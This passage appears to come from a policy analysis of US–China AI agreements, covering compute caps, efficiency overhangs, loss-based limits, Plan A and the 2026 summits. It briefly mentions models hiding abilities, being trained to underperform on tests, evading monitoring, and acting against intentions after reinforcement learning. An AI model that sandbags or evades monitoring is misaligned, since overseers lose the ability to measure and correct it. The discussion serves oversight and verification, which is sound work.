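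Three people at the AI Futures Project call progress stored up during a slowdown an "overhang", and almost every way of slowing AI creates one. If a cap on training lasts a year while methods improve sixfold, labs can raise the effective compute of their next run sixfold as soon as the cap ends. Until then, the unused methods can leak or a rival can steal them. The three would therefore limit research on pretraining methods too. They still think a cap with an overhang is worth having unless the harm from the later rush outweighs the benefit of the extra time.

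Limits on research are the hardest of these to verify, because a few people with a few chips can test a new idea. But if most of the past efficiency gain came from methods that need scale, as Gundlach and colleagues found, developers can't prove the most valuable ideas without large experiments, which inspectors have some chance of seeing.

The alternative is to let research continue but keep the results secret, which delays a hidden project. But secrecy also keeps the methods from inspectors and the other government, which then has to guess how far its rival has got.

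### OpenAI's loss limit and Kaplan's objections

A limit on ability doesn't weaken as training becomes more efficient, because a method that makes a model stronger also brings it closer to the limit. In November 2026 Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed limits of this kind based on pretraining loss and other measurements. Developers would promise not to cross each limit until they met a specific milestone in understanding and monitoring AI. Mowshowitz quotes a commenter from METR who thought loss was a much better basis for limits than compute alone, because efficiency gains seem to explain a large part of the recent acceleration.

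Pachocki named four weaknesses of loss as a measure: it is hard to compare between labs, it has no direct link to tests a developer could act on, it leaves out progress after pretraining, and nobody knows how low it can go. Larsen and colleagues think a third party could solve the first problem fairly easily with a shared test set.

Kaplan welcomed the idea of shared measures but raised three objections to a limit based on loss:

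- It ignores reinforcement learning. A loss limit would have stopped OpenAI's GPT-4.5 before the more capable o3. Faisal (2026), in *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve*, reports a similar pattern at Anthropic, where Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had nearly the same loss but scored 130, 133 and 140 on the company's capability index. Kaplan concludes that a model's loss shows roughly the least it can do but not the most.
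- Developers can cheat. According to 凤凰网's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), Kaplan thinks a lab could change its training so that the loss looks worse while the model stays just as strong, at almost no cost.
- It would push labs towards more reinforcement learning, which Kaplan considers more likely to produce models that act against people's intentions. Anthropic has thousands of training environments for this stage and has evidence that faulty ones contributed to some recent incidents.

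Larsen and colleagues give an extreme example of cheating. A model that never wrote the letter Z could be extremely capable, but its loss would be infinite on any text containing a Z. Auditors would spot that trick at once. To catch subtler tricks, they would have to read the training code and data, and perhaps train the model further to bring out abilities its developer had hidden.

The first objection shows that a loss limit is incomplete, as Pachocki had already said. It becomes much more serious if current pretrained models are already good enough for reinforcement learning to turn them into AI that outdoes the best human AI researchers. Larsen and colleagues find this plausible, and such systems could then probably build even smarter ones despite the limit. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, adds a point about efficiency from Anthropic's response, that labs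 could use a pause in pretraining to look for better ways to train.

Kaplan would track three things alongside loss: a model's ability after all its training, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI is speeding up AI research. Faisal reports that auditors inside the labs would check the numbers. These measures cover more than loss alone, but a developer can also keep a test score low by training the model to do badly on the test. Each company also favours a measure it already has, since OpenAI proposed its own loss measure and Kaplan's comparisons use Anthropic's version of Epoch AI's index.

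A limit would also be hard to time. If developers set one 0.05 below OpenAI's current loss, OpenAI would reach it in about four months at the faster pace Cotra and Denain measured for 2026, compared with more than two years at the old pace. Negotiators who misjudged the pace could easily agree on a limit that labs would pass before it took effect.

The main difficulty between states is that a government needs access to a rival's model to measure its loss or test its abilities, but does not need the rival's permission to estimate how many chips a data centre holds. A leader that accepts a shared ceiling also gives up its advantage, because the follower can catch up while the leader waits.

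A workable agreement would probably need to use compute to identify where inspectors should look and tests to determine what a developer may do next. McCandlish similarly advises regulators to consider what a model can do and how fast AI is speeding up research, as well as the size of a single training run.

### Plan A and the sharing of algorithms

The most detailed proposal for a US–China agreement is Plan A, which the AI Futures Project released in July 2026. *total research transparency would be nice* describes it as an arms-control deal. The two countries would regulate frontier AI together, so that each could take time to work on safety without worrying that the other was racing ahead.

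As *Executive summary* explains, each country would first declare its computing infrastructure. The whole world would then stop new training runs, probably with checks that data centres were only running existing models. After long negotiations, training would resume under "total research transparency", which would require frontier companies to publish their algorithms and give others access to their models. According to *AI Futures Project Releases Plan A* (2026), AI would scale up quickly in the early 2030s and pause in the mid-2030s at the level of human geniuses, so that researchers could work on alignment. Millions of such systems would follow.

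Plan A defends publishing every algorithm, even though hidden projects could read them too, because almost all the chips that could use them would be in audited data centres. backslashN argues that Anthropic's disclosure undermines this premise, because if frontier models can be trained with fewer than 10²⁶ operations, unmonitored chips could soon be dangerous, and perhaps already are.

Plan A aims to track 98.5% of chips. The world had the equivalent of about 20 million H100s in April 2026, so the untracked 1.5% would come to about 300,000, enough for nine simultaneous three-month training runs of 10²⁶ operations. Those chips would belong to many owners in many places, and someone would probably notice if the 33,000 needed for one run were brought together. If training efficiency rose sixfold in a year, a hidden project would then need to gather only 5,500.

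Plan A also assumes that no one will be able to build untrackable computing power for about ten years. A hidden project with a hundredth of the monitored compute would stay below today's frontier for that long only if methods improved by no more than a factor of about 1.6 a year, which is slower than any published estimate. The plan tries to slow this improvement by steering labs towards larger runs instead of new algorithms, and methods that need scale would be less useful to a small hidden project. But because new methods are published, the hidden project could use each one from the day it appears.

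In reply to backslashN, Vladimir Nesov argues that what matters is how much compute the dangerous abilities take. If Claude Fable 5 took 3 × 10²⁶ operations, and the methods that labs found in 2026 cut this to a third, an equally good model would still take 10²⁶. This is a fair correction, though it rests on Nesov's guesses about Anthropic's models. But if efficiency improves sixfold a year, then after about 14 more months a hidden cluster of 1,000 H100s could train such a model in a year. Another commenter concludes that Plan A's pause would have to be shorter than intended.

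*Executive summary* concedes that the pause can't stop every covert project and that the risk grows with its length. So the premise that algorithms are safe to share looks reasonable for a year or two but weak for ten. After that, Plan A's safety depends on the monitored sites being far enough ahead to defend against whatever a hidden project builds.

### The talks of September and November

The two governments have not come close to anything of this kind. Roytburg (2026) reported in *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* on 24 September that they had just held their first AI dialogue, even though President Trump was publicly rejecting guardrails. At the White House that week, President Xi called for AI to stay under human control while Trump resisted new curbs, according to The Business Times' *‘Under human control’* (2026).

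The Trump-Xi summit ended on 25 September without a binding agreement on AI. *Trump-Xi Summit Yields AI Dialogue, No Agreement* (Mills, 2026) reports that Trump intended to leave AI regulation "exactly where it is" and that the two sides agreed only to keep talking and to discuss a way to notify each other of incidents. The White House said that a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" would meet by November (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*).

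On 19 November the US and Chinese presidents met again in Shenzhen and agreed on "minimum guardrails" for AI. They discussed superintelligence but not what the word means, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). The US had tightened its chip restrictions just before the meeting, and its rule on rented chips took effect the same day.

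By these accounts, neither summit produced a limit on training or a way to inspect data centres. A channel for reporting incidents could still help in a crisis without requiring either country to reveal how many chips it has. A compute agreement would require that disclosure, which is harder for China while it depends on smuggled and rented chips that Washington is trying to cut off.

### Is a deal now more urgent, or just harder?

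Efficiency gains make an agreement more urgent and harder to verify. Inspectors who started today could catch a training run of 10²⁶ operations by watching sites with tens of thousands of chips. If they started in two years, they would have to find sites with about 900 chips to stop a model of the same ability. Plan A's verification technology needs one to two years of development, and in that time efficiency gains of sixfold a year would shrink the sites 6- to 36-fold. Governments therefore have good reason to fund the technology now, before they agree on what to use it for.

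Harder verification can also make a deal less likely, because a government gains less from a promise it can't check and may decide to buy chips instead.

How much this matters depends on what the agreement is meant to prevent. If the aim is to keep everyone from ever having a certain ability, compute limits will fail within a few years at current rates. If the United States and China only want to stop each other from racing ahead, counting chips should work for longer, because finding new methods at the frontier takes far more compute than copying old ones. Under Greenblatt's formula, a hidden project with as many researchers as the monitored labs but a hundredth of their research compute would improve its methods only about an eighth as fast. It could copy what the labs publish but would struggle to overtake them as long as they kept advancing. If they stopped, even a project that slow would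 eventually pass them, so a slowdown is easier to enforce than a long pause.
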